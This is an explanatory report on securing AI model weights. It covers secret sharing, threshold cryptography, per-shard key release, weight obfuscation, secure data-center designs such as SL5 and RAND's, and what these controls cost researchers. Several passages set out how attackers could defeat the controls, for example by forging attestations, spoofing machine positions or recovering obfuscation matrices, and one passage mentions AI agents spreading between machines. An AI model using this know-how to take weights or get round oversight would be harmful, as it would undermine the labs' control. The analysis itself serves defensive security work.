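*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. This is because each possible group of five needs a lock that they can't open but each of the other six can, and there are 462 such groups. Shamir's method achieves the same result with one number per person.

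The simplest case uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the lab wants to split the secret number 11 among Ana, Ben and Carla so that any two of them can recover it. It picks a random slope, in this case 5, and uses the line

f(*x*) = 11 + 5*x* (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is the value of the line at *x* = 0. Each person receives the value at another point:

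- Ana gets f(1) = 16.
- Ben gets f(2) = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- Carla gets f(3) = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9.

To recover the secret, Ana and Ben first work out the slope. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 2 the value changes by 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from Ana's point to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11.

Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her 16 fits a secret of 11 with a slope of 5, but it also fits a secret of 3 with a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the lab chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. More computing power would not help her. The remainders are essential because in ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, Ana could infer from her share that the secret was less than 16.

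To require *k* of *n* people, the lab replaces the line with a random curve that takes *k* points to determine:

f(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the secret, *p* is a prime number larger than both *s* and *n*, and the lab picks the other coefficients at random. Any *k* shares are enough to compute the secret, but *k* − 1 shares leave every possible secret equally likely. For a 32-byte wrapping key, each share is also about 32 bytes long.

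#### Changing the shares but keeping the secret

The lab can replace all the shares without changing the key. If it draws a new line through the same secret, say 11 + 8*x*, Ana's share becomes 2, Ben's becomes 10 and Carla's becomes 1. An attacker who stole Ana's old share of 16 last year and Ben's new share of 10 today would calculate the secret as 5 instead of 11. Shamir recommends changing shares frequently, so that an attacker can't collect them one at a time over several years. Ana, Ben and Carla must also destroy their old shares, because any two of those still give the secret.

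The same step deals with people who leave, because a former employee's share stops being useful once the others have new ones. Some people can also hold more than one share. In Shamir's example, signing a company's checks takes three shares, and each executive holds one, each vice president two, and the president three. The president can therefore sign alone, which an AI lab would probably want to avoid for its weights.

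#### What the scheme takes on trust

The machine that creates the shares sees the whole key, so someone who controls it doesn't need any shares. The basic scheme also relies on the holders to hand over their true shares. If Ben gives 5 instead of 4, he and Ana calculate a secret of 10, which is wrong, but Ben has now seen Ana's share and can work out the real secret. Cryptographers have since designed schemes in which the holders can check one another's shares.

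### Using a split key without rebuilding it

Shamir imagined a company in which each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signature key. The signing device accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the check and destroys the copy. Shamir points out that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it stores no secrets. It must still be protected against tampering, since someone who had altered it could keep the copy of the key.

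Similarly, if an AI lab combined the shares on an ordinary server, whoever controlled the server at that moment could copy the wrapping key and would never need the shares again.

#### Threshold cryptography

In threshold cryptography, several parties use their shares of a key to jointly perform an operation, such as decrypting a file, without ever assembling the key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe the usual arrangement, in which one party holds the key, as a single point of failure for both secrecy and availability.

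Ana's and Ben's shares can show how this works. In one family of public-key encryption methods, the encrypted message includes a number *c*, and decrypting the message requires *c* raised to the power of the private key. In this example, the private key is 11, *c* is 64, and all arithmetic is modulo 103, where the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps.

1. Ana raises 64 to the power of her share, 16. She gets 66 and sends it to a server.
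2. Ben raises 64 to the power of his share, 4. He gets 61 and sends it to the server.
3. The server calculates 66² ÷ 61 = 14, where dividing means finding the number that gives 66² when multiplied by 61, modulo 103.

The answer is 64 to the power of 28, since 2 × 16 − 4 = 28. The powers repeat every 17 steps, so this equals 64 to the power of 11, the result the whole key would have given. The server never receives 11, 16 or 4. It could find them by trial and error with numbers this small, but not with keys of realistic size.

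The lab could use this method to unwrap a data key while keeping the wrapping key split. But the job would still receive the whole data key and use it to decrypt the weights, so someone who controlled the job's machine could take both the data key and the weights.

There is no such simple way to combine partial results for AES, a standard cipher that key services often use for wrapping. Brandão and Peralta invite designs for threshold AES, for several public-key methods and for creating keys jointly. Joint creation would remove the machine that sees the whole key at the start. Each team must supply a specification, open-source code and speed measurements, and prove that its design stays secure when some participants break the rules. NIST was still hearing previews of proposals in September and October 2026, with 24 talks, so the process has not yet produced a standard that a lab could follow.

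#### Hardware quorums

Hardware security modules offer a more established compromise. Many can require a quorum, for example three of five people who each insert a smart card and enter a PIN. In some products, the cards hold shares from which the module rebuilds a key internally, while in others the module holds the key and counts the approvals. These features are standard in security engineering, but AI companies have published little about whether they use them for weights.

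With a quorum, the whole key still exists in one place, inside the tamper-resistant module. The lab has to trust the module's software and its maker, as well as the computer that shows people what they are approving. If that computer is compromised, three people may think they are authorizing one backup while the module receives a request for a different one.

| Method | Where the whole wrapping key exists | How an attacker could get or use it |
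|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | In the key service, all the time | Take over the approval software, or get a bad request approved |
| Shares combined on a server | On the server, while people use it | Collect enough shares, or control the server at that moment |
| Hardware quorum | Inside the module | Collect enough cards and PINs, deceive their holders, or break the module |
| Threshold cryptography with a jointly created key | Nowhere | Collect enough shares, or deceive their holders |

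### The chance of losing enough shares

Suppose *n* people hold shares, any *k* shares are enough, and an attacker has the same independent chance *p* of getting each one. The chance of getting at least *k* shares is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With three of five shares required and a 5% chance for each, the terms for three, four and five stolen shares are 0.113%, 0.003% and almost zero. They add up to about 0.12%, compared with 5% if one person held the whole key.

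That result depends heavily on the shares being exposed independently. All five people may use laptops that one administrator manages, or run the same AI agent with access to their files. Whoever made the shares may have kept a copy. If there is a 1% chance that one such failure exposes every share, the total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the shared failure.

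Requiring more people also makes the key harder to use. If each holder is absent 10% of the time, the chance that enough of them are present is as follows:

| Shares required, out of five | Attacker gets enough, if independent | With a 1% shared failure | Enough holders present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 91.9% |
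| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 59.0% |

Once the lab accounts for the shared failure, raising the requirement from three shares to five hardly changes the risk, but it leaves the key unusable 41% of the time. The lab would do better to keep the requirement at three and give the shares to holders with different managers, offices and types of device.

Shamir suggests setting the number of shares, *n*, to 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the number needed to recover the key. For *k* = 3, this gives five shares. The lab can then recover its key after a disaster destroys two shares, and an attacker who steals two of the remaining three cannot recover it. But any three of the five holders can block the use of the key by refusing to take part, and Shamir warns that too much veto power can paralyze a group.

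### Where split keys fit

The best keys to split are those that people use rarely and deliberately. One is a key service's root key, which protects the service's other keys or lets someone set the service up again. Another is the key that encrypts backups. A lab may need an old checkpoint only once a year, so waiting several hours for three people to meet does little harm.

Requiring several people is a poor fit for training jobs, because hardware fails at any hour and jobs need to restart automatically. If each of the five people is reachable only 30% of the time at night, the chance of reaching at least three is 16%. Otherwise, thousands of accelerators would sit idle until morning. People could approve the whole run in advance, but the key service would then need access to the wrapping key all night to release data keys to restarting jobs. Splitting the wrapping key among people would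 no longer protect it.

Services can hold the key shares instead of people. The invented lab could run two key services under separate administrators, preferably in different clouds, and require both to take part in each decryption. Each would independently check the job's grant, code and machine and respond within seconds, without waking anyone. An administrator of one service could then no longer decrypt weights alone. This arrangement gives no protection if both services accept the same forged attestation, and it adds another system whose failure can stop training.

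A lab can combine these designs. Suppose five of the invented lab's eleven checkpoints have gone unused for a month. The lab could re-encrypt their shards with new data keys, wrap those keys under a key split among five people, and delete the old copies. The ordinary key service would continue to serve the other six checkpoints automatically. An attacker who took control of that service could then decrypt at most 12 TB of weights instead of 22.

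A split root key has a similar limit. It prevents one person from rebuilding the key service elsewhere or restoring it from a stolen backup. But while the service is running, it uses its wrapping keys without approval from the people who hold the root shares, so an attacker who can send requests that the service accepts doesn't need the root key.

### Emergency access

Every lab needs a way to reach its weights when the normal controls fail, for example because the approval service is down or a bad update has locked out everyone who could fix it. RAND's experts warned that a few employees may each hold this "break glass" access alone.

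Employees who can bypass the share requirement alone can cancel most of the benefit of splitting a key. Suppose the invented lab requires three of five shares for its root key, but three other employees can each get around the requirement. If each person has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting at least one of those three accounts, compared with a 0.12% chance of getting at least three of the five shares.

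Splitting the emergency credential among five people would reduce its risk to the same 0.12%, or 1.1% with the shared failure. Split keys suit this purpose well because emergencies are rare and people are involved anyway. An approval rule is less suitable because the approval software may be the part that has failed. For the same reason, the people holding the emergency shares should be able to contact each other and combine the shares without the lab's usual login system.

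An attacker can also cause an emergency by knocking the access service offline. This may be easier than defeating the service if the emergency procedure has weaker checks than the normal one, because tired staff will start that procedure themselves. The emergency procedure should therefore still identify which job needs which checkpoint and give access to nothing else. It can also notify people outside the group using it, as Google does when a developer overrides its code check.

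After each emergency, the lab should replace the credential itself, not just the shares, because one of the people who handled it may have kept it or a copy may remain on some machine. The lab also has to practice recovering the key, so that it notices when shares are lost. If two of the five people have lost their shares, the remaining three can still recover the key, but one more loss would make recovery impossible. The lab could then no longer decrypt any checkpoint whose only data keys are wrapped under that key.

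## Using different keys for different parts of the weights

The invented lab already encrypts each of its 64 shards with a separate data key, but its key service gives all 64 keys to any job that passes the checks. When four machines serve the model, an attacker who takes over one of them can therefore read the full 2 TB. If the key service gave each machine only the keys for the shards it loads, the same attacker could read 16 shards, or 500 GB.

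Each per-shard key works by itself, so a thief with 32 of them can read half the checkpoint. If a lab instead splits one key with Shamir's scheme and requires three shares, a thief with two shares can't decrypt anything.

### How labs divide a model across machines

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. A model with a trillion weights is too large for one accelerator, so labs divide it in one or more of these ways:

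- Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. Each machine holds a block of consecutive layers and sends its results to the machine with the next block.
- Tensor parallelism divides the model within layers. Each accelerator holds a slice of a layer's weights and computes part of that layer's result.
- Expert parallelism divides the model by expert. It suits mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them.

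*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, describes dividing weights by layer and within layers. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains dividing them by expert and gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. All of DeepSeek-V3's experts must still be in memory during training, so spreading them over many accelerators saves a lot of memory.

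Labs usually combine these methods with data parallelism, in which several copies of the model process different text at the same time. With four copies, the key service has to give each shard's key to four machines.

Dividing a layer requires very fast connections. According to NVIDIA, bandwidth between servers is about a tenth of the bandwidth within one, so labs usually keep all the slices of a layer in the same server. An attacker with root access to that server could request the keys for every slice, so separate keys would add little. Separate keys would help more if each accelerator had its own identity and kept its keys where the server could not read them, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for SL5.

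In a mixture-of-experts model, each machine needs its share of the experts and the layers that every token uses. If experts make up 95% of the weights and every machine has a copy of the other 5%, a machine with 1/64 of the experts holds about 6.5% of the weights.

### How per-shard keys could follow the division

A training job normally splits its checkpoint files the same way it splits the model. Each accelerator's process writes the part it holds, and all the processes write at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a training checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight. A third of this is a high-precision copy of the weights, and the rest is two running averages that the training algorithm uses. At that rate, the invented lab's training checkpoint would be 12 terabytes, but a thief who only wanted to run the model could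 ignore the running averages, which make up two-thirds of it.

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ByteDance uses to save and load checkpoints. The system stores the weights in many files and adds one index file, which lists every piece of the model, its position in the model and where it is stored. When a job loads the checkpoint, the software uses the index to work out which pieces each machine needs.

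A key service could use the same information:

1. When a training job saves a checkpoint, each machine generates a data key, encrypts its shard and asks the key service to wrap the key. Saving doesn't require permission to unwrap anything.
2. When a job loads the checkpoint, each machine contacts the key service separately. The service checks the grant, the code and the machine.
3. The service checks the machine's position in the model, such as the block of layers it will run, and looks up in the index which shards that position needs.
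4. It releases only those data keys, encrypted so that only that machine can read them.
5. It records the release and refuses to give the same machine the keys for another position.

The lab has to sign the index file. Otherwise, someone who can edit the file could make one machine appear to need all 64 shards.

### Why the gain depends on the release rules

One of the 64 keys exposes 31.25 gigabytes, or 1.6% of the checkpoint. But an account that may request all 64 exposes the whole checkpoint, just as it would with a single key. For an identity *x*, the exposure is

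(number of different shards whose keys *x* can obtain) ÷ 64

All the machines in a job often share one workload identity. If the key service receives only that identity, it can't give different machines different keys. It also needs each machine's own identity, which attestation can provide, and the machine's position in the model, which normally comes from the orchestrator. An orchestrator administrator could claim that one machine was in each position in turn and collect all the keys in 64 requests. The record in step 5 prevents this.

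Ordinary repairs can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose the lab serves the model on 64 machines, and failures cause the orchestrator to assign every machine a random position once a day. After *T* days, a compromised machine will have seen on average

1 − (63/64)ᵀ

of the model, or about 76% after 90 days. The weights don't change while the lab serves the model, so shards from different days fit together. The lab can prevent this by reserving each machine for one position, at the cost of keeping spare machines for every position.

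Per-shard keys don't protect against malicious code in the job. The same program usually runs on every machine, so a program written to leak weights could send each shard from the machine that holds it. Someone with read access to the weights who is allowed to run unreviewed code could therefore still copy the whole model, and so could anyone who stole their account.

Someone who breaks into machines one at a time would have to compromise 64 of them. If each machine had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, there would be a 47% chance of losing at least one and almost no chance of losing all 64. The machines run the same software, though, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably lets them into the others. Per-shard keys may slow an attacker who spreads quickly between machines, as the AI agents did at Hugging Face, and give the lab more chances to notice. But they're unlikely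 to stop an attacker who controls the cluster.

### Training that shows every machine the whole model

Fully sharded data parallelism is a common way to save memory in training. Each machine permanently stores only part of the weights, for example one of 64 shards. To compute a layer, the machines send each other their parts of it, so every machine briefly has the complete layer. Each machine then deletes the parts it received and moves on to the next layer.

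If a job divides the weights in no other way, every machine receives every layer during each training step. Someone who controls one machine can save each layer as it arrives and so obtain the whole model, even though that machine was given only one shard key. Encrypting network traffic doesn't help, because the compromised machine is one of the intended recipients.

A lab can limit the exposure by also dividing the model by layer. Suppose it divides 64 machines into eight groups, gives each group one-eighth of the layers, and uses fully sharded training only within each group. A compromised machine then receives only the eight shards of its own group.

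| How 64 machines divide the model | Keys each machine needs | Share of the model that a thief on one machine can see |
|---|---|---|
| By layer | One | 1.6% |
| By expert, with 5% of the weights on every machine | One for its experts and one for the shared layers | 6.5% |
| Eight blocks of layers, each fully sharded among eight machines | One | 12.5% |
| Fully sharded, with no other division | One | 100% |

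It is unclear how often the last case occurs at frontier labs. Wan and colleagues report that, over six months on ByteDance's platform, jobs using PyTorch's fully sharded method ran on 25 GPUs on average, while jobs using Megatron-LM, which supports the other divisions, ran on 301. Users typically chose Megatron-LM for large language models and the fully sharded method for models that generate video or speech. So most of ByteDance's large language model jobs probably did not expose the whole model to every machine.

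### When a job restarts on a different number of machines

A job often loads a checkpoint onto a different number of machines than the job that saved it, which engineers call resharding. The lab may have removed faulty machines, for example, or may be fine-tuning the model on a smaller group. Wan and colleagues counted how often this happened on ByteDance's platform in six months:

| Reason for resharding | Times |
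|---|---|
| Restarting pretraining | 1,870 |
| Moving to another stage of training | 13,080 |
| Running an evaluation | 19,844 |

That is about 190 times a day across models for text, images and video. People couldn't carefully approve each new assignment of keys, so the key service would have to make them automatically.

Some changes in the number of machines are easy to handle. If the invented lab saves a checkpoint from 64 machines and reloads it on 48, with the model still divided by layer, each machine needs one and a third shards. Each must therefore receive the keys for two shards, which expose 3.1% of the model instead of the 2.1% it needs.

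Changing the type of division is much worse. Suppose the lab saved the shards by layer, but a new job divides every layer among its 64 machines. Each machine now needs a small slice of every layer, and therefore of every shard, so the key service has to give every machine all 64 keys. Any one machine could then decrypt the whole checkpoint if it could also download the complete files.

The lab could avoid this by encrypting smaller pieces. If it cut each shard into 64 slices, each with its own key, it would have 4,096 pieces of about 488 megabytes. Under either division, a machine would need 64 of the 4,096 keys, enough to decrypt 1.6% of the model. The keys would total only 131 kilobytes, but the rules for releasing them would be harder to check.

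ByteDance used to reshard checkpoints with separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new copy. These jobs took 31 minutes on average when training had to resume. With per-shard keys, such a job would need every key throughout, and it would leave another copy of the model to protect. ByteCheckpoint's approach is safer because each machine picks out its own pieces while loading.

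More than half of the reshardings on ByteDance's platform were for evaluations. A lab could avoid many of these by letting evaluators query a copy of the model that is already running, which requires no keys.

### Existing designs with many keys

No AI lab appears to have publicly described giving different machines the keys to different parts of a model, though some may do it. Several published systems use many keys or encrypt a model in many pieces, but they usually let one authorized program decrypt the whole model.

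The closest proposal is *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a file format for distributing models to customers. It encrypts each tensor (a table of weights) with its own data key. For a 32-billion-parameter model with 707 tensors, the keys and related information add only 178 kilobytes to the file. The loading software can decrypt just the tensors it needs, which would suit a model divided across machines.

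But a master key wraps all the data keys in the file, and the key server releases that master key after checking the recipient. A machine that needs one tensor can therefore decrypt all 707. To adapt the format for per-shard release, a lab would keep the master key inside the key server and have the server unwrap individual data keys.

CryptoTensors also leaves the names and dimensions of the tensors unencrypted so that existing software can read them, though it does protect them against tampering. Anyone who copied a lab's files could learn a good deal about the model's design without any key, and the lab might want to keep the design of an unreleased model secret too.

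A file can be encrypted in pieces that all share one key. *Tensor Encryption*, the documentation for tensorizer, a model-loading tool from the cloud company CoreWeave, describes encrypting weights in chunks of up to 2 mebibytes. Programs can decrypt these chunks independently, which makes loading faster, but the documented method uses one key for the whole file. A lab could still use a different key for each shard by storing each one in a separate file.

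Google's general storage encryption goes further, though it isn't specific to weights. Google Cloud's *Default encryption at rest* (May 2024) explains that Google splits data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypts each with its own data key, so a leaked data key exposes only one chunk. The storage system also checks whether a job is allowed to read a given chunk, which is close to the rule that per-shard keys require.

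The storage service is the weak point. It normally receives the unwrapped data keys and decrypts the chunks before passing them on. Google Cloud uses one or more wrapping keys for each service, so someone who controlled the storage service might be able to have every chunk decrypted. An AI lab would be safer giving the keys directly to the machines that run the model, so that the storage system holds only encrypted shards.

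### What part of a model is worth

If a thief gets only some of the shards, the damage depends on how useful they are without the rest. A single shard of the invented lab's model contains about 15.6 billion weights, as many as some complete models. But it would probably be useless by itself, because its layers take inputs that only the earlier layers can produce. A thief with 63 of the 64 shards would have 98.4% of the weights and could try to train a replacement for the rest.

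The cost of that training gives a way to measure the value of a fragment. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, divide the computing power needed to produce an equally good model from stolen parts by the computing power needed to train the original:

ratio = cost of rebuilding the model ÷ cost of training it

A ratio near zero means that the thief has almost everything of value. A ratio of one means that the stolen parts save nothing.

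#### Missing the most important weights

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took a small set of weights that had an especially large effect on a model's answers, set them to zero, and kept the real values separately as a kind of key. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test in which a model sorts images into 100 categories, fell to 1.02%, about what guessing would achieve. Putting the real values back restored the model.

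The result shows that a model can be almost complete and still not work. But it comes from fairly small image and language models, and Wang and colleagues chose the weights that would do the most damage. A thief who is missing a random shard would lose a mixture of important and unimportant weights. Wang and colleagues point out that networks usually have more weights than they need and most weights contribute little, which suggests that the thief could often do without some of the model.

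#### Parts that do not fit together

Long and colleagues tested a different kind of damage. They altered a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights so that each layer could no longer correctly process the output of the layer before it. The model still had all its layers, but it predicted text about as badly as an untrained model.

They then trained the damaged model to see how quickly it recovered, measuring its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Its perplexity started above 60,000, and lowering it to 20 took at least 60% of the computing power needed to reach 20 from scratch. The thief's ratio was therefore at least 0.6. An earlier proposal, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), had aimed for a ratio above one, so that extracting a model would cost more than training it.

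This probably overstates how hard it would be to repair a model with one shard missing, because Long and colleagues disrupted every connection between layers, whereas 63 shards stolen from the same checkpoint would still fit together. It's also uncertain whether results for a model with a billion weights apply to one with a trillion.

#### Which shard is missing

How the lab divides the model also affects how useful the other shards are to a thief. If the missing shard is a block of middle layers, the thief can connect the layers on either side, and the model would still run, though less well. This works because most language models have skip connections that carry information past each layer. If the missing shard contains the first layer's table for turning tokens into numbers, the model can't process text until the thief trains a new table.

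A missing group of experts would cause more widespread but milder damage. Suppose each layer has 128 experts, the model uses eight of them for each token, and the thief lacks two in every layer. If the model uses all its experts equally often, it would select a missing expert for about 12% of tokens in any one layer. In a model with 60 such layers, nearly every token would need a missing expert at least once, but most of the eight experts selected in each layer would still be available. As *HAPMoE* (2026) explains, developers train models to spread the load among experts, so the thief can't count on the missing ones being rarely used.

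A thief who can also send prompts to the lab's running model could use its answers as training data for the repair. Some thieves don't need all of the model's abilities.

None of these experiments removed a random shard from a very large model and measured how much work it took to repair the model. Until a lab has tested this on its own models, it should assume that a thief with most of the shards has the model, though a thief with only one or two is probably still far from having it.

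### Making old shards useless

A thief might steal a few shards every month until the set is complete. Changing the data keys doesn't protect shards the thief has already decrypted. Long and colleagues propose changing the weights themselves, so that parts stolen at different times no longer fit together. They designed the method for strangers who train a model together over the internet, where each participant holds some of the layers and nobody should be able to collect them all.

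A model with one weight in each of two parts shows the idea. The first part multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The lab now picks a random number, say 3. It multiplies the first weight by 3 and divides the second by 3:

- The old weights are 6 and 2, and 6 × 2 = 12.
- The new weights are 18 and 2/3, and 18 × 2/3 = 12.

The model works exactly as before, but a thief who stole the first part before the change and the second part after it has 6 and 2/3, which multiply to 4. In a real model, the random number is a matrix, which is a large table of numbers. For the version of Llama that Long and colleagues used, the matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, so the thief can't guess it.

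Their software changed the weights 10,000 times with almost no effect on the model's predictions. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by about 3% and took 10% more GPU memory. They ran these tests as simulations on single machines, so the slowdown and memory use could be different on a large cluster.

A lab that stores checkpoints wouldn't need to do this every 30 seconds. It could apply a new random change whenever it re-encrypts a checkpoint and then delete the old version. This would have a similar effect to replacing the shares of a split key, but it would not protect against someone who collected all the shards between two changes.

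A thief can also get around the method by seeing the numbers that pass between two parts of the model before and after a change, if the model was processing the same text both times. The thief can then calculate the random matrix and make the stolen parts fit. Long and colleagues consider this impractical in their system, where it is hard to arrange for the same text to appear twice. It might be easier at an AI lab, because a thief with a query credential could send the same prompts again.

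## What these controls cost researchers

Researchers at the invented lab could once run any code they liked on any checkpoint. Now they need a grant, a reviewed program and an approved machine. How much this slows them down depends on their work. Many only need a model's answers, which they can get with a query credential. Others start programs that read the weights, but they never look at the numbers themselves. The controls most affect the few who want to explore the weights freely.

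### Which work needs the weights

| Work | What a query credential covers | What still needs weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting pretraining | Nothing | The training job, though no person has to read them |
| Fine-tuning | Trying out the result | The job that trains the model |
| Evaluation | Most tests that score answers | Tests that retrain the model or examine its internal activity |
| Interpretability | Experiments with prompts and answers | Reading or changing weights and internal activity |
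| Debugging a failed run | Checking whether a checkpoint still gives sensible answers | Finding out which weights went wrong |

These controls add almost no delay when researchers restart pretraining after a hardware failure, because the grant lasts for the whole run and the job fetches its own token. A crash caused by a bug takes longer to recover from, because someone has to review the new code before the job can restart. If the review takes two hours and 10,000 accelerators sit idle, the lab loses 20,000 accelerator-hours, or $60,000 at an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour. The lab can avoid some of this delay by reviewing likely fixes in advance. For example, the approved program could include settings to skip a bad batch of data or go back to an earlier checkpoint, which an engineer could use without changing any code.

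Most fine-tuning can run as a prepared job. The researcher chooses a checkpoint and supplies training data and a few settings. A reviewed program trains the model, stores the new checkpoint and gives the researcher a credential to query it. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service already work this way with customers who never see the weights. Prepared jobs don't suit a researcher who is inventing a new training method, because the method is new code that has to be reviewed. The researcher can develop it on a small model first and ask for a review once it works, but some problems only show up at full size, so getting it to work on the large model will probably take several rounds of review.

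Evaluators lose little if someone else keeps a copy of the model running for them. If the lab produces a new checkpoint every day, it needs a service that loads each one, runs the tests and shuts it down. To find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, some evaluators also need to train the model to stop refusing requests, and they can use the prepared fine-tuning job for that.

These controls make interpretability research harder to support. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which discusses the benefits and risks of publishing weights, argues that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters and internal patterns, which an ordinary query interface doesn't give.

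A lab could offer a richer interface that returns the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers each layer passes to the next, but not its weights. However, this activity can reveal the weights. If a layer only multiplied its input by one weight, an input of 3 and an output of 6 would show that the weight was 2. A real layer multiplies by a large table of weights. If the table has 16,384 rows and columns, about 16,384 sufficiently different inputs and their outputs are enough, in principle, to calculate all of it. An interface that returns raw activity therefore needs nearly as much protection as the weights. Summaries, such as how strongly the model responds to a particular concept, are safer, but they limit researchers to finding what someone has already thought to measure.

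Code review also slows the work. A researcher whose experiments take 20 minutes each can do 24 in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing add half an hour to each one, that falls to nine. In exploratory work, the researcher often can't use the wait to prepare the next experiment, because it depends on the result of the last one.

An engineer debugging a failed run has much the same problem. The engineer would normally open the checkpoint, look at some numbers and decide where to look next. A reviewed diagnostic program can replace part of this by reporting, for every layer, the largest weight, the average and whether any values have stopped being valid numbers. Ten figures for each of 60 layers come to only 2,400 bytes, so they reveal very little about the weights. But the program only catches failures that its programmers foresaw. The engineer has to write a new diagnostic for an unfamiliar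 failure, and four rounds with half an hour of review each would add two hours.

### The SL5 draft's rules for code near weights

In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work all happen inside the Weight Enclaves. Because only tested and signed code may run there, a researcher can't run a few lines, look at the result and then write the next few.

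The enclaves sit inside a wider research network that has no connection to the outside world. In the wider network, people and AI models can run code without full human review, provided it runs on confined machines with few privileges. This is mainly for experiments that AI models write themselves, which can send requests to a model in an enclave but can't read its weights. Models that the lab considers less dangerous can also run in this network. Researchers can therefore try out ideas quickly and go through testing and signing only for code that has to touch the protected weights.

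The draft leaves each lab to choose how fast its hardware lets data leave an enclave. Suppose the invented lab wants a full copy of its 2 TB model to take at least a year. The limit is then

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At four bytes per token, about 16,000 tokens of text could leave the enclave every second, which is enough for hundreds of people to query the model at once. The model's internal activations are much larger. If each of 60 layers produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for one token total about 2 megabytes and would take 31 seconds to leave. Interpretability researchers would have to analyze them inside the enclave, with signed code, and take out only the results.

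Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by combining results before they leave the enclave, or by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. Removing the reasoning would inconvenience safety researchers who study it, because they too would have to work inside the enclave.

Training across several sites may become impossible. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, and anything above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues describe a speculative workaround in which the sites train separately and physically ship their updates to each other once a day.

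Everyday work would change too, because all access points to the wider network have to be in shielded rooms where the draft allows no wireless devices or video calls. New datasets and other outside material wait in a staging area until they pass screening for hidden attacks. Two authorized people must be present in the shielded rooms at all times, and anyone without the highest of five clearance levels needs a continuous escort from someone who has it. If the invented lab's 300 researchers all worked in these rooms and only the 20 readers had that clearance, each reader would have 14 colleagues to escort. The lab would have to clear many more researchers or sharply limit how many use the network.

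Nobody yet knows how well research would go under these rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether checks on sequences of approved operations are feasible for training and interpretability. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. Trials there might produce the first measurements.

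### RAND's design for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that gives up much more flexibility. It runs only models that have finished training. The software is fixed, few people may enter, and connections to the outside are limited. Some of these connections pass through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. For the most critical components, RAND recommends using formal methods to prove mathematically that they meet their specifications.

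RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit general use and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. Such a facility could serve people who only need a model's answers, but an interpretability researcher who wanted a new measurement would presumably have to wait until someone redesigned and rechecked part of the software.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether a lab at SL5 could still run models for users as an open question. RAND says it could, using existing technology, as long as the software rarely changes. The SL5 draft leaves more room for research, but it depends on accelerators with security features that may not be available in time.

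### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that meeting stricter standards in the company's research environments took substantial engineering work and incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research".

After pausing research jobs that let frontier models execute code, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited form of code execution, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. When the company published its account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, were also on hold because they had not moved to the new environments. "We are very far from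 everything running back to normal," said Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, according to the news site Forkast.

Credentials account for only part of this, and OpenAI does not say how much. It lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, new network controls, continuous security testing and much wider monitoring. The change closest to separating credentials is a reduction in standing privileges, the permissions that people or programs hold all the time. Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, in addition to any slowdown from encryption.

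Some of the delay might have happened without the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had separately concluded that Astra might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level.

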